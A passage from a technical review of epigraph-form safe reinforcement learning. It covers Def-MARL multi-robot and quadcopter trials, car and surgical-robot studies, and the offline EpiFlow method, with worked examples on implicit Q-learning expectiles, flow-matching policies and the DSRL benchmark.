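For a single robot, this rule finds the right policy but not $z^*$. In the three-route example, the detour is the best route at every threshold from 0.5 to 7, so the search ends at 7 instead of at $z^* = 6$. The drone still takes the detour, but a slightly higher threshold would send it past the power line, so small errors in the safety network matter more than they would at $z^*$.

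The buffer $\xi$ guards against such errors by keeping the search away from the threshold where the policy turns unsafe. Near that threshold, a neural network's predictions fall between −0.5 and 0.5 because it tends to smooth out the jump in the margin at the safety limit. The table adds results for two intermediate buffers to those given earlier for the line-forming task.

| Buffer $\xi$ | Robots that stayed safe | Average cost |
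|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

Zhang and colleagues used 0.4 in their main simulations.

The rule for combining thresholds has a gap. The proof needs each robot to stay safe when the threshold falls below its own $z_i$, but it shows this only for the team's worst margin. Suppose a team of two has three plans:

| Plan | Return | Robot 1's margin | Robot 2's margin | Best at thresholds |
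|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −1 | above 7 |
| B | 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | below 1.5 |

Only plan C is safe for both robots. Robot 2 is safe under plan B, so its threshold is 7. Robot 1 is safe under plan A, so its threshold is the top of the search range. The team adopts the lower threshold, 7, and follows plan B, under which robot 1 fails. The theorem assumes that different thresholds lead to different costs, which is impossible with only three plans. Adding suitable intermediate plans would satisfy the assumption over the relevant range, but the problem would remain.

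The gap made no visible difference in the experiments. In six simulated tasks with three robots, 96.9% to 99.0% of robots stayed safe when they shared their thresholds, and 97.9% to 99.0% stayed safe when each used its own.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy on 8 robots and tested it on up to 512 at the same density. With 512 robots, 99.5% stayed safe when they didn't share thresholds and 99.9% when they did. At 99.5%, two or three of the 512 robots break the constraint on a typical run.

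### How hard the Lagrangian baselines were to beat

Using the same settings for all eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL kept nearly all robots safe and performed the tasks well. The baselines either were unsafe or performed them poorly, depending on their settings and the task. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it from 32 starting conditions.

Two of the three main Lagrangian baselines were in effect fixed penalties. Their multipliers started at 1 or 5 and were updated with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the value in the official code. At that rate, an average violation of 1 would raise the multiplier by only 0.01 over 100,000 updates. The third baseline used a rate of 0.003, the smallest at which the constraint had an effect, and its training was unstable.

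On a task where each robot heads for its own goal, Zhang and colleagues also tested the Lagrangian method with a constraint on the worst violation over time, the safety measure Def-MARL uses, instead of on the sum of violations. The policy was unsafe with a learning rate of 0.1. With 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the final cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. The form of the constraint therefore doesn't explain the difference between the methods on that task.

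Nobody tuned the baselines separately for each task, although an engineer with a single task would. The results are therefore good evidence that Def-MARL needs less tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned Lagrangian method. Def-MARL's results also depend on its settings. Changing the range of training thresholds by up to 50% made little difference, but cutting it to a quarter lowered the share of safe robots from 99.0% to 93.8%, and doubling it raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228. Training took about six hours on one graphics card, the same as for the Lagrangian method and an hour longer than with a fixed penalty.

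### Trials with real drones

Zhang and colleagues ran Def-MARL on small quadcopters called Crazyflies. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals on the other side, with no drone assigned to a particular goal. They compared Def-MARL with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan, then plans again.

| Controller | Successful runs out of 16 |
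|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 (100%) |
| Central MPC | 0 (0%) |
| Central MPC, goals assigned in advance | 14 (87.5%) |
| Separate MPC on each drone, goals assigned in advance | 10 (62.5%) |

Central MPC failed every time because it sent only the nearest drone towards the goals and left the others behind. Assigning the goals mostly fixed this and reduced Def-MARL's lead to two runs. The separate controllers failed because each assumed that the other drones would keep a constant velocity, so drones sometimes came too close to one another. Def-MARL also succeeded on all nine runs with seven drones.

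In another trial, two drones had to keep a moving target in view from behind obstacles. They lost sight of it for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with central MPC and 251 with separate MPC. The Def-MARL drones had learned to wait on opposite sides of an obstacle and take turns watching. Every run was safe with Def-MARL and with central MPC, but with separate MPC, 7 of 16 runs were safe.

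These trials show that a policy trained in simulation can work on real hardware. They don't help in choosing between thresholds and multipliers, because none of them included a Lagrangian method.

### Solvers that use the equations of motion

EFPPO and Def-MARL treat the simulator as a black box. If the designer has a formula for the dynamics, other methods can use it directly.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation*, described earlier, avoids the threshold by using the safety value $V_s$ to limit the allowed actions. Neither $V_s$ nor the highest safe return depends on $z$, so a grid needs one fewer dimension. However, the solver must then directly approximate the highest safe return, which has jumps. An error in $V_s$ also changes which actions the solver allows.

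*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) addresses the same problem over a finite time and uses the safety value as a constraint in MPC. Without such a constraint, MPC may choose a plan that is safe to its last step but ends in a state with no safe continuation, because it plans only a short way ahead.

*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) keeps the threshold and replaces the grid with a physics-informed neural network. This kind of network learns from an equation, here the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for $\hat V(t,x,z)$ given earlier, instead of from simulated runs. Such training picks random times, states and thresholds, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the discrepancy. It also fits the known values at the end of the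 task. This works in higher dimensions than a grid does, but the network satisfies the equation only approximately, and a small discrepancy in the equation doesn't guarantee a small error in the value.

For this reason the framework adds a verification step based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns test results into a bound on future errors. In its simplest form, the designer runs the finished controller from $N$ random starting states and notes the highest predicted value among the runs that failed. Only states with predictions above that cut-off count as safe. If another start comes from the same distribution, the probability that it lies above the cut-off and still fails is at most

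$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

because each of the $N+1$ runs is equally likely to be the failure with the highest prediction. With 999 test runs, that is 0.1%. The bound needs no assumption about how well the network learned. But it is an average over starting states, so it doesn't certify any particular one, and it holds for the real system only if the test runs represent that system accurately. The same check would work for EFPPO, which already has a simulator.

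### Cars in traffic

*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* applies the method to a car that must follow a planned path and speed without hitting anything. The margin measures how much a rectangle around the car could grow before touching an obstacle, so it is 0.2 if the rectangle could grow to 1.2 times its size. As in Def-MARL, one network predicts the tracking cost and another the worst margin. The car finds $z^*$ by running the bisection at every control step, rather than using a network trained to predict it. The search takes about 2.5 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond step.

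The comparison covers PPO-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian (a similar method with a deterministic policy) and a controller that uses barrier functions without learning. The tests combined a real electric car with simulated traffic. The table gives the tracking cost (lower is better) in each scenario.

| Scenario | Epigraph | PPO-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change 1 | 5.67 | 5.79, unsafe | 8.54 | 6.72 |
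| Lane change 2 | 5.23 | 6.54 | 8.43 | 6.58 |
| Overtaking 1 | 4.86 | 0.93, unsafe | 11.94, unsafe | 8.75, unsafe |
| Overtaking 2 | 4.53 | 1.92 | 12.56 | 9.40 |
| Intersection, straight on | 2.94 | 2.79, unsafe | 8.80 | 9.37, unsafe |
| Intersection, left turn | 3.71 | 11.64, unsafe | 9.76, unsafe | 6.97 |

Only the epigraph controller was safe in all six scenarios. PPO-Lagrangian clearly did better in the second overtaking scenario, where it was also safe, had less than half the tracking cost and kept a slightly wider margin (0.38 against 0.32). But in the first overtaking scenario, which differs only in the speed of the other moving vehicle, PPO-Lagrangian kept to the planned path and drove into an obstacle.

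Both Lagrangian methods started with a multiplier of 5. Varying the starting value between 4 and 6 changed PPO-Lagrangian's tracking cost but did not make it much safer. Raising the epigraph method's largest threshold from 10 to 30 hardly changed its training. But each method had only one training run and one comparative test per scenario, so chance could explain any single entry in the table.

### Shared control of a surgical instrument

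*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* gives the least favourable results for the epigraph form. A human and a robot both push on one instrument, which must follow a straight line, go around an obstacle and return to the line. During training, either a second learned policy or a fixed spring-like rule stands in for the human. The baselines are MADDPG and recurrent MAPPO, multi-agent algorithms that subtract fixed penalties for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and there is no Lagrangian baseline.

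The table compares the epigraph method with recurrent MAPPO when the partner is a learned policy. The score combines progress, tracking and penalties. The danger zone is anywhere within 7.5 millimetres of the obstacle.

| Obstacle | MAPPO score | Epigraph score | MAPPO time in danger zone | Epigraph time in danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 353 | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| Cube | 308 | 91 | 2.3% | 0% |
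| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | 294 | 127 | 5.1% | 0% |

On the sphere, neither MAPPO nor the epigraph method entered the danger zone, but MAPPO spent 61% of the time within a centimetre of its edge and the epigraph method only 3%. The epigraph method's caution gained nothing there, but it helped on the shifted cube, where MAPPO touched the obstacle on 1.1% of steps and the epigraph method never did. With the spring-like partner, all three methods avoided the danger zone around the sphere, and the epigraph method scored 400, between MADDPG's 452 and MAPPO's 384.

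The scoring slightly favours the baselines because it gives them, but not the epigraph method, credit for moving away from the obstacle as they return to the line. This can't explain the difference in tracking, which the study measures separately. The safety network uses Fisac and colleagues' discounting, which can make a distant failure look safe, so the method also requires a predicted margin of at least 0.05.

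The ranking changed when two human operators replaced the simulated partner and used a force-feedback device to steer around the sphere. Each operator completed five runs with each of six robot policies.

| Method | Partner in training | Successful runs out of 10 | Steps in contact with the obstacle | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | spring-like rule | 10 | 1.9% | 551 |
| MADDPG | learned policy | 9 | 0% | 787 |
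| MAPPO | spring-like rule | 10 | 2.1% | 625 |
| MAPPO | learned policy | 7 | 0.4% | 899 |
| Epigraph | spring-like rule | 10 | 0% | 543 |
| Epigraph | learned policy | 10 | 0% | 668 |

The epigraph policy trained with the spring-like rule was the fastest of the six and the only one that mostly pushed in the same direction as the operator. MAPPO's policy with a learned partner, which had done well in simulation, pushed against the operator almost all the time. The trial had only two operators, who had also supplied the data for calibrating the device, so it shows that the epigraph policies can work with a person, but not that they would do better than the others with surgeons in general.

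## Learning the values from a fixed dataset

EFPPO and Def-MARL can try any manoeuvre in simulation, but an offline learner has only a fixed set of recorded flights. EpiFlow, the method of Tayal and colleagues, learns the epigraph value from such a dataset. The maximum over actions in the recursion is hard to estimate because the dataset contains the outcomes of only a few of the possible actions.

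### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Ordinary Q-learning fits $Q(x,a)$ to the target $r(x) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')$. A neural network gives values even for headings that the drone never took in the recorded flights. Those values are guesses, and taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high. If the errors on 100 unrecorded headings are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest error is about 2.5 on average.

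An online agent would try the heading, see the poor result and correct its estimate. Offline, the error stays, and the recursion passes it back to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1 at every step can add up to 100. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the value function to stop Q-values from exploding where there are no data.

The minimum in the recursion keeps a safety value at or below the current margin, so the value can't grow without limit. But a small error can still change its sign. Suppose the drone is so close to the power line that every action ends in failure, with a value of −1. If the network outputs +0.3 for one untried throttle setting, the maximum over actions makes the state look safe, and the states leading to it may look safe too.

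Most earlier methods either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the values of unrecorded ones. With either approach, the designer must choose how much improvement to give up for protection against bad estimates. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) instead learned the values without evaluating any unrecorded actions.

### An upper expectile in place of the maximum

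The simplest way to avoid unrecorded actions is to average over the recorded ones, which gives the value of the behaviour policy. If half of the recorded flights from the depot were direct, 20% took the detour and 30% waited, the average return is 6.5. But the goal is to learn the value of the best action.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the average with an expectile. The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimises

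$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^\tau(X - m)\big], \qquad L^\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary least squares and $m$ is the mean. Setting the derivative to zero shows what happens for other values:

$$\tau\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0, X - m\}\big] = (1-\tau)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0, m - X\}\big].$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, a value above $m$ gets nine times the weight of a value the same distance below it. For the returns 10, 6 and 1 with the shares given earlier, the balance point is 9.3, where the weighted distance above, $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7$, and the weighted distance below, $0.1 \times (0.2 \times 3.3 + 0.3 \times 8.3)$, are both 0.315. At $\tau = 0.99$, the balance point is 9.93.

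IQL trains a state value and an action value in alternation:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L^\tau\big(Q(x,a) - V(x)\big)\big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(r(x) + \gamma V(x') - Q(x,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Both losses use only recorded actions. To limit overestimation further, IQL trains two copies of $Q$ and uses the lower of their two predictions when it fits $V$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value that any policy can reach using actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes. If no recorded flight took the detour, the drone cannot discover it with any choice of $\tau$, and the highest safe return it can learn is 1.

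Because each $V$ feeds into the $Q$ of the state before it, IQL can combine the good first half of one recorded flight with the good second half of another. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze with a reward of 10 at the goal, using a dataset of one optimal run and 99 runs of random moves. IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ came close to the true values, while the values from a method that learned the behaviour policy's values and improved on them only once fell to almost zero away from the goal.

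They found the same pattern on standard benchmarks. The one-step method they compared against was Onestep RL, and the strongest competing method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unrecorded actions. The figures are total normalised scores.

| Tasks | Onestep RL | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running tasks | 685 | 699 | 692 |
| Six mazes for a four-legged robot | 125 | 304 | 378 |

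The walking and running data contain many near-optimal runs, so there is little to combine. The larger mazes have few or none.

A higher $\tau$ approximates the maximum better but makes the fit harder, because the fit then depends on a few extreme records. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the walking and running tasks. IQL is still in use, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting. An upper expectile is conservative only compared with the maximum. It is never below the average, so that paper is wrong to describe it as more conservative than a simple average.

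### EpiFlow's losses

EpiFlow applies the same idea to the epigraph recursion. Let $\hat Q(x,z,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $x$ with threshold $z$ and then acting as well as possible. For each recorded transition, the algorithm draws a threshold $z$ from a range $[z_{\min}, z_{\max}]$ supported by the data, computes $z' = (z - r)/\gamma$, and uses the losses

$$L_{\hat Q} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\min\{\ell(x),\, \gamma \hat V(x',z')\} - \hat Q(x,z,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

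$$L_{\hat V} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L^\tau\big(\hat Q(x,z,a) - \hat V(x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The record contains no thresholds, but they can be chosen during training because the next state doesn't depend on the current threshold $z$, and the next threshold can be calculated from $z$ and the recorded reward. The same recorded flight can therefore be used to train with a threshold of 3 in one update and 8 in the next.

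Tayal and colleagues learn the reward value $V_r$ and the safety value $V_s$ separately, with standard IQL-style losses. Each has its own action value, fitted by squared error to the right-hand side of its own recursion:

$$Q_r(x,a) \leftarrow r(x) + \gamma V_r(x'), \qquad Q_s(x,a) \leftarrow \min\{\ell(x),\, \gamma V_s(x')\}.$$

$V_r$ and $V_s$ are then upper expectiles of $Q_r$ and $Q_s$ over the recorded actions.

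The last ingredient is a penalty for breaking the decomposition bound:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; \hat V(x,z) - \min\{V_r(x) - z,\, V_s(x)\}\big\}\Big].$$

The penalty $L_{\text{reg}}$ is one-sided, so it is zero when $\hat V$ is below the bound. The network for $\hat V$ minimises $L_{\hat V} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$, and Tayal and colleagues use $\tau = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. Neither term is enough alone. They note that without the recursion, the network could make the penalty zero by pushing $\hat V$ towards $-\infty$.

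### The three routes with a learned threshold

In the three-route example with $\gamma = 1$, suppose the action values are exact and only the maximum at the depot is approximate. At a threshold of 3, the direct route scores −1, the detour 0.5 and waiting −2. If these make up 50%, 20% and 30% of the data, the mean is −1 and the 0.9-expectile is −0.08, while the true maximum is 0.5. Because the learned value is negative, it rules out a threshold of 3, even though the detour meets it.

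The learned $z^*$ is the threshold at which the expectile is exactly zero. Around the answer, the detour scores 0.5, the direct route −1 and waiting $1 - z$, so the balance is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1 \times \big(0.5 \times 1 + 0.3\,(z - 1)\big),$$

which gives $z = 2.33$. The table shows how the learned values change with $\tau$.

| $\tau$ | $V_r$ | $V_s$ | Learned $z^*$ | Best route at that threshold |
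|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.2 | −0.33 | waiting |
| 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | detour |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 1.47 | 2.33 | detour |
| 0.99 | 9.93 | 1.94 | 5.90 | detour |
| exact maximum | 10 | 2 | 6 | detour |

At $\tau = 0.9$, the reward value is only 7% too low, but the threshold is less than half its correct value. The detour is the rarest route in the dataset, and its surplus is capped at its margin of 0.5. Waiting, however, counts more heavily against the threshold as $z$ rises.

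The drone still correctly takes the detour. At a threshold of 2.33, the detour scores 0.5, the direct route −1 and waiting −1.33, and the detour scores highest at every threshold between 0.5 and 7. The policy can be right even when the value is badly wrong, because the value is used only to pick a threshold, and any threshold in the right interval gives the same choice. An operator who reads 2.33 as a forecast of the drone's return will err on the cautious side by underestimating it.

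The learned threshold, unlike the exact one, also depends on the units of the margin. It is 2.33 with margins in metres, 1.001 in kilometres and −8.11 in centimetres. The drone takes the detour in all three cases.

This luck may not hold when there are several decisions in a row, because each state's expectile feeds into the action values of the state before. Suppose the detour has a bend, and 90% of the recorded flights that took it cut the corner and failed with a margin of −1. The best continuation at the bend is still worth 0.5, but the 0.9-expectile there is −0.25, so the detour now looks unsafe from the depot. The learned threshold drops to about 0.80, where waiting is the best choice, and the drone earns 1 instead of 6. With $\tau = 0.99$, the value at the bend is 0.375 and the drone takes the detour again.

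Discounted margins make the problem worse in tasks that never end. In these tasks, an action that keeps the drone safe forever and reaches the threshold has a value of exactly 0, and every other action has a negative value. For every $\tau < 1$, the expectile is then negative if even one recorded action falls short. So with exact arithmetic, a threshold passes only if *all* recorded continuations are safe and reach it, whereas a maximum would require only one. EpiFlow's networks presumably don't reproduce these exact values, but we can't tell from the losses how far off they are.

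### Why $\hat V$ collapses onto $V_s$

Tayal and colleagues report that without the penalty the learned $\hat V$ nearly ignores the threshold. For their boat task, they plot $\hat V$ over the river at thresholds of −49, −30, −15, −5 and 0. The five maps are almost identical without the penalty but clearly different with $\lambda = 0.25$. This evidence is only visual and comes from one task with a two-dimensional state, but it fits what the recursion predicts.

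Their explanation is that $z$ enters the recursion only through a shifted argument, so a network trained on limited data can ignore it with little error. Ignoring it in fact adds no error, because $V_s$ is an exact solution of the recursion, the case $\kappa = 0$ in the family $V_\kappa$, where $\kappa$ multiplies $J - z$. More data wouldn't help, since $V_s$ fits every possible transition. A new network also typically outputs small values everywhere, and starting from zero leads to $V_s$.

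After a complete collapse, the search for $z^*$ gives the top of the range wherever the drone can stay safe. The action values also no longer depend on the threshold, so the drone picks the route with the widest margin and waits. A partial collapse is more dangerous because the threshold can be far too high while the return still affects the choice of action.

The bound $\hat V(x,z) \le V_r(x) - z$ rules out every member of the family with $\kappa < 1$. At a high enough threshold, $V_\kappa(x,z)$ equals $\kappa\,(V_r(x) - z)$. Since $V_r(x) - z$ is negative there, multiplying it by a number below 1 moves it closer to zero, which puts it above the bound. Members with $\kappa > 1$ may satisfy the bound, but they all have the correct $z^*$. This requires sampling thresholds above $V_r(x)$, because a flat function may satisfy the bound at lower thresholds.

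The penalty bounds an otherwise unlimited error but doesn't remove it. At the depot, the bound still allows a threshold of 10, which the recursion has to lower to 6.

The penalty is also a soft constraint. Suppose a state has one recorded action and its target $q$ lies far above the bound. The network minimises $\tau (q - \hat V)^2 + \lambda \hat V$ plus a constant, which puts $\hat V$ at

$$q - \frac{\lambda}{2\tau} = q - 0.14.$$

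One fit therefore lowers the value by only 0.14, no matter how large the violation is. The reductions accumulate over many rounds because each round computes its targets from the values lowered in the previous round.

In principle the penalty doesn't conflict with the expectile. Raising every action's value can't lower an expectile, and adding a constant to all of them shifts it by the same constant. So if all three values use the same $\tau$ and fit the data exactly, the learned $\hat V$ satisfies the bound built from the learned $V_r$ and $V_s$, just as the true values do. With estimation noise, however, the penalty acts when a random error puts $\hat V$ above the bound but not when an error puts it below. On balance this makes the values more cautious, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens the effect.

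### Thresholds that leave the sampled range

The algorithm draws $z$ from a fixed range, but the target needs $\hat V$ at $z'$, which may lie outside it. Let $c = r/(1-\gamma)$ be the return from collecting the reward $r$ forever. The threshold update can then be written

$$z' - c = \frac{z - c}{\gamma}.$$

Each step therefore multiplies the threshold's distance from $c$ by $1/\gamma$, as it does any error in the threshold.

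In the boat task, the reward two units from the goal is −0.2, so $c = -20$. A threshold of 0 becomes 0.20 after one step, and a threshold of −49 becomes −49.3. If the range runs from −49 to 0, both new thresholds fall outside it. The network must then estimate a value at a threshold it wasn't trained on, just as it must for actions missing from the dataset. Clipping $z'$ back into the range is also unsafe because it can leave $V_s$ as the only solution.

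The value at an extreme threshold is known, unlike the value of an unrecorded action, because the decomposition bound is exact when $z$ is low enough or high enough (for the drone, below −1 or above 11). A designer could therefore choose a range that covers the thresholds in between and use $\min\{V_r(x') - z',\, V_s(x')\}$ whenever $z'$ falls outside it. This replaces an extrapolation in $z$ with two estimates that don't depend on $z$.

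When EpiFlow chooses actions, it finds $z^*$ separately at each state, as So and Fan's controller does, so the drift arises only when it trains the values.

### Lucky transitions

An expectile over actions is deliberately optimistic because the agent can choose its action, but the agent can't control randomness in the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues first considered a simpler version of IQL with a single network, which takes the expectile of $r(x) + \gamma Q(x',a')$ over recorded next states and next actions together. They rejected it because a high target may come from a "lucky" sample that led to a good state. Their separate $V$ solves this problem for returns because the squared loss for $Q$ averages over next states, and the expectile is then taken only over actions.

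This separation works only if $Q$ averages over the random outcomes of each action. The dataset usually contains only one outcome for each state and action, so a large network trained for long enough can memorise that outcome instead. The expectile then treats chance differences between neighbouring records as if they came from the agent's choice of action.

Take the delivery that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, with a margin of 1 and a true expected return of 5. If $\hat Q$ memorises the outcomes, the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is zero when

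$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times z,$$

so thresholds up to 9 pass. If $\hat Q$ averages correctly, the largest threshold that passes is 1, as before. The same data can therefore give 1 or 9, depending on how closely the network fits them, and neither is right.

The consequences are more serious for safety. The table shows the highest failure rate at which a manoeuvre still counts as safe if it leads at random to one of two margins. These rates are calculated without discounting, at a threshold so low that the return has no effect.

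| Margin when safe / when failed | $\hat Q$ averages outcomes | $\hat Q$ memorises outcomes, $\tau = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / −10 | 50% | 90% |
| 25 / −1 | 96.2% | 99.6% |

Tayal and colleagues used margins of 10 and −10 in the first version of their paper and 25 and −1 later. Under the later margins, a state counts as safe if just 0.44% of its recorded actions are safe, compared with 10% under the earlier ones, so the change offsets much of the expectile's pessimism. This helps when outcomes differ because of the actions chosen, but the loss treats a rare lucky outcome the same way as a rare good choice.

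EpiFlow assumes deterministic dynamics, under which no outcome is due to luck. The first version of the paper leaves random and adversarial settings to future work. That version also cites noise as the reason for stopping at $\tau = 0.9$, since a more extreme expectile could overfit a few lucky outcomes.

### From values to a policy

To choose actions, EpiFlow first finds $z^*(x)$ for each state by bisection on the learned $\hat V$. If no threshold passes, it uses $z_{\min}$. Nearly every action meets a threshold this low, so the agent chooses among actions by margin and tries to recover safety.

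The fallback can also apply to safe states. If 96% of the recorded flights from the depot were direct, and the detour and waiting made up 2% each, the 0.9-expectile would be negative at every threshold. The drone would then act as if in an emergency and wait, which in this example lowers its return by 5 units but does no harm.

Taking the action with the highest $\hat Q(x, z^*(x), a)$ would bring back the maximum over unrecorded actions, so the policy has to stay near the behaviour policy. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes two common ways to do this after IQL. One is to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The other is to train a policy to maximise $Q$ directly, with a penalty for straying from the data. EpiFlow's first version used weighted imitation, and its later version uses penalised maximisation.

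Both versions need a model of the recorded actions, and an average won't do. If half of the pilots steered 30 degrees left around a pylon and half steered 30 degrees right, the average heading leads straight into it. EpiFlow uses flow matching, which turns random noise into realistic actions by moving it along a learned velocity field. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a recorded action $a$, a noise vector $\eta$ and a number $u$ between 0 and 1.
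2. Compute the point $\eta_u = (1-u)\,\eta + u\,a$ on the straight line from the noise to the action.
3. Adjust the velocity network $v(x, \eta_u, u)$ towards $a - \eta$, the direction of that line, by squared error.

Many such lines cross, so the network learns their average direction at each point. At $u = 0$, this average points towards the mean action. As $u$ grows, the position becomes a better indicator of which action the line leads to, and the paths separate towards left and right. To generate an action, the program starts from new random noise and follows the velocities from $u = 0$ to $u = 1$.

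### Weighted imitation in the first version

The first version, *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built the preference for good actions into the flow model itself. It multiplied each record's loss by

$$w(x,a) = \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[\hat Q(x,z^*(x),a) - \hat V(x,z^*(x))\big]\Big).$$

If training is exact, the model produces each action with probability proportional to $w(x,a)$ times its probability under the behaviour policy. This distribution solves a regularised problem in which the policy maximises the advantage $\hat Q - \hat V$ minus $1/\beta$ times its statistical distance from the behaviour policy. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar weighting and so avoids the extra networks that earlier guided models needed.

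An exponential weight is never zero, so an unsafe action that occurs in the dataset always keeps some probability. At the learned threshold of 2.33 with $\beta = 1$, the weights change the share of direct flights from 50% to 31%, detours from 20% to 56%, and waiting from 30% to 13%. A drone that drew its action from this model would still break the safety limit on nearly a third of its flights. A larger $\beta$ reduces this share quickly, but then a few records dominate the training.

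The first version dealt with the problem when choosing an action, by drawing eight candidates from the flow model and taking the one with the highest estimated value. In the example, the drone flies direct only if none of the eight candidates is the detour, which happens on about 0.15% of flights. This method adds computing time, because each candidate takes five steps along the velocity field and the bisection for $z^*(x)$ also has to run at every time step.

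The first version also stated the epigraph recursion without the maximum over actions, as if $\hat V(x,z) = \min\{\ell(x), \gamma \hat V(x',z')\}$ held for every recorded transition. This is false when the recorded action isn't the best one. For example, at a threshold of 3, a recorded direct flight would give the depot a value of −1 instead of 0.5. The error didn't affect training, because the expectile already replaced the missing maximum. The later version corrects the formula and makes the decomposition bound part of the theorem. The first version had introduced that bound only as a training penalty.

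### The one-step actor in the later version

The later version trains the flow model on the recorded actions without weights and calls it the teacher, $\mu_\zeta(x,\eta)$. A second network, the actor $\mu_\omega(x,\eta)$, maps the state and the noise to an action in a single pass. The scheme follows an algorithm called flow Q-learning. With $\hat Q$ in place of the ordinary action value, the actor's loss has the form

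$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\hat Q\big(x, z^*(x), \mu_\omega(x,\eta)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\mu_\omega(x,\eta) - \mu_\zeta(x,\eta)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term rewards actions with a high epigraph value, and the second keeps the actor's action close to the one the teacher produces from the same noise vector. Because the second term compares the two actions separately for each noise vector, the actor doesn't average going left and going right into an action that hits the pylon.

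The actor doesn't take the threshold as an input. EpiFlow searches for $z^*(x)$ only during training, and the finished controller uses neither the search nor the value networks, so it is much faster than choosing among eight candidates, but nothing checks the actor's output at run time.

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* trains its policy in the same two stages, but its safety value has no threshold. The method therefore doesn't need to take a threshold as input or search for one. However, a separate safety value can't be used to tell whether the return and the safety margin predicted for an action come from the same continuation.

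Unlike the value losses, the first term of the actor's objective evaluates $\hat Q$ at the action the actor produces, which may not be in the dataset. A bad estimate there does less damage than in ordinary Q-learning. It can make the policy worse, but the error can't spread through the values because the targets for $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ don't depend on the actor.

Only the distance penalty restrains the actor, and its weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Half of the noise vectors lead the teacher to the direct route. If the detour is one unit away in action space, moving there raises $\hat Q$ from −1 to 0.5 and adds a penalty of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 1.5 and no action in between is better, the best actor still takes the direct route for those noise vectors and breaks the safety limit on half of its flights. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the actor goes wherever $\hat Q$ is most overestimated.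 *ReFORM* says in its abstract that distance penalties in general limit improvement and may still let unfamiliar actions through.

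## What the offline experiments show

In simulated tests, EpiFlow rarely or never breaks its safety limits, and it usually gets higher returns than the equally safe methods that Tayal and colleagues compare it with. But on several tasks its return is barely better than that of the worst episode in the data, and other papers report much higher returns on those tasks from policies that also count as safe.

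### The benchmark and its scores

Most of the tests use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety Gymnasium has 21 tasks, in which robots must run under a speed limit or reach goals without touching obstacles. Bullet Safety Gym has eight similar tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks in traffic.

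To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms online, including PID Lagrangian methods, under many cost limits. They then removed episodes that were too similar in reward and cost. Each dataset therefore mixes cautious and reckless behaviour, and often contains safe episodes with high reward that a learner can imitate.

DSRL rescales both the reward and the cost of a policy:

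$$R = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad C = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

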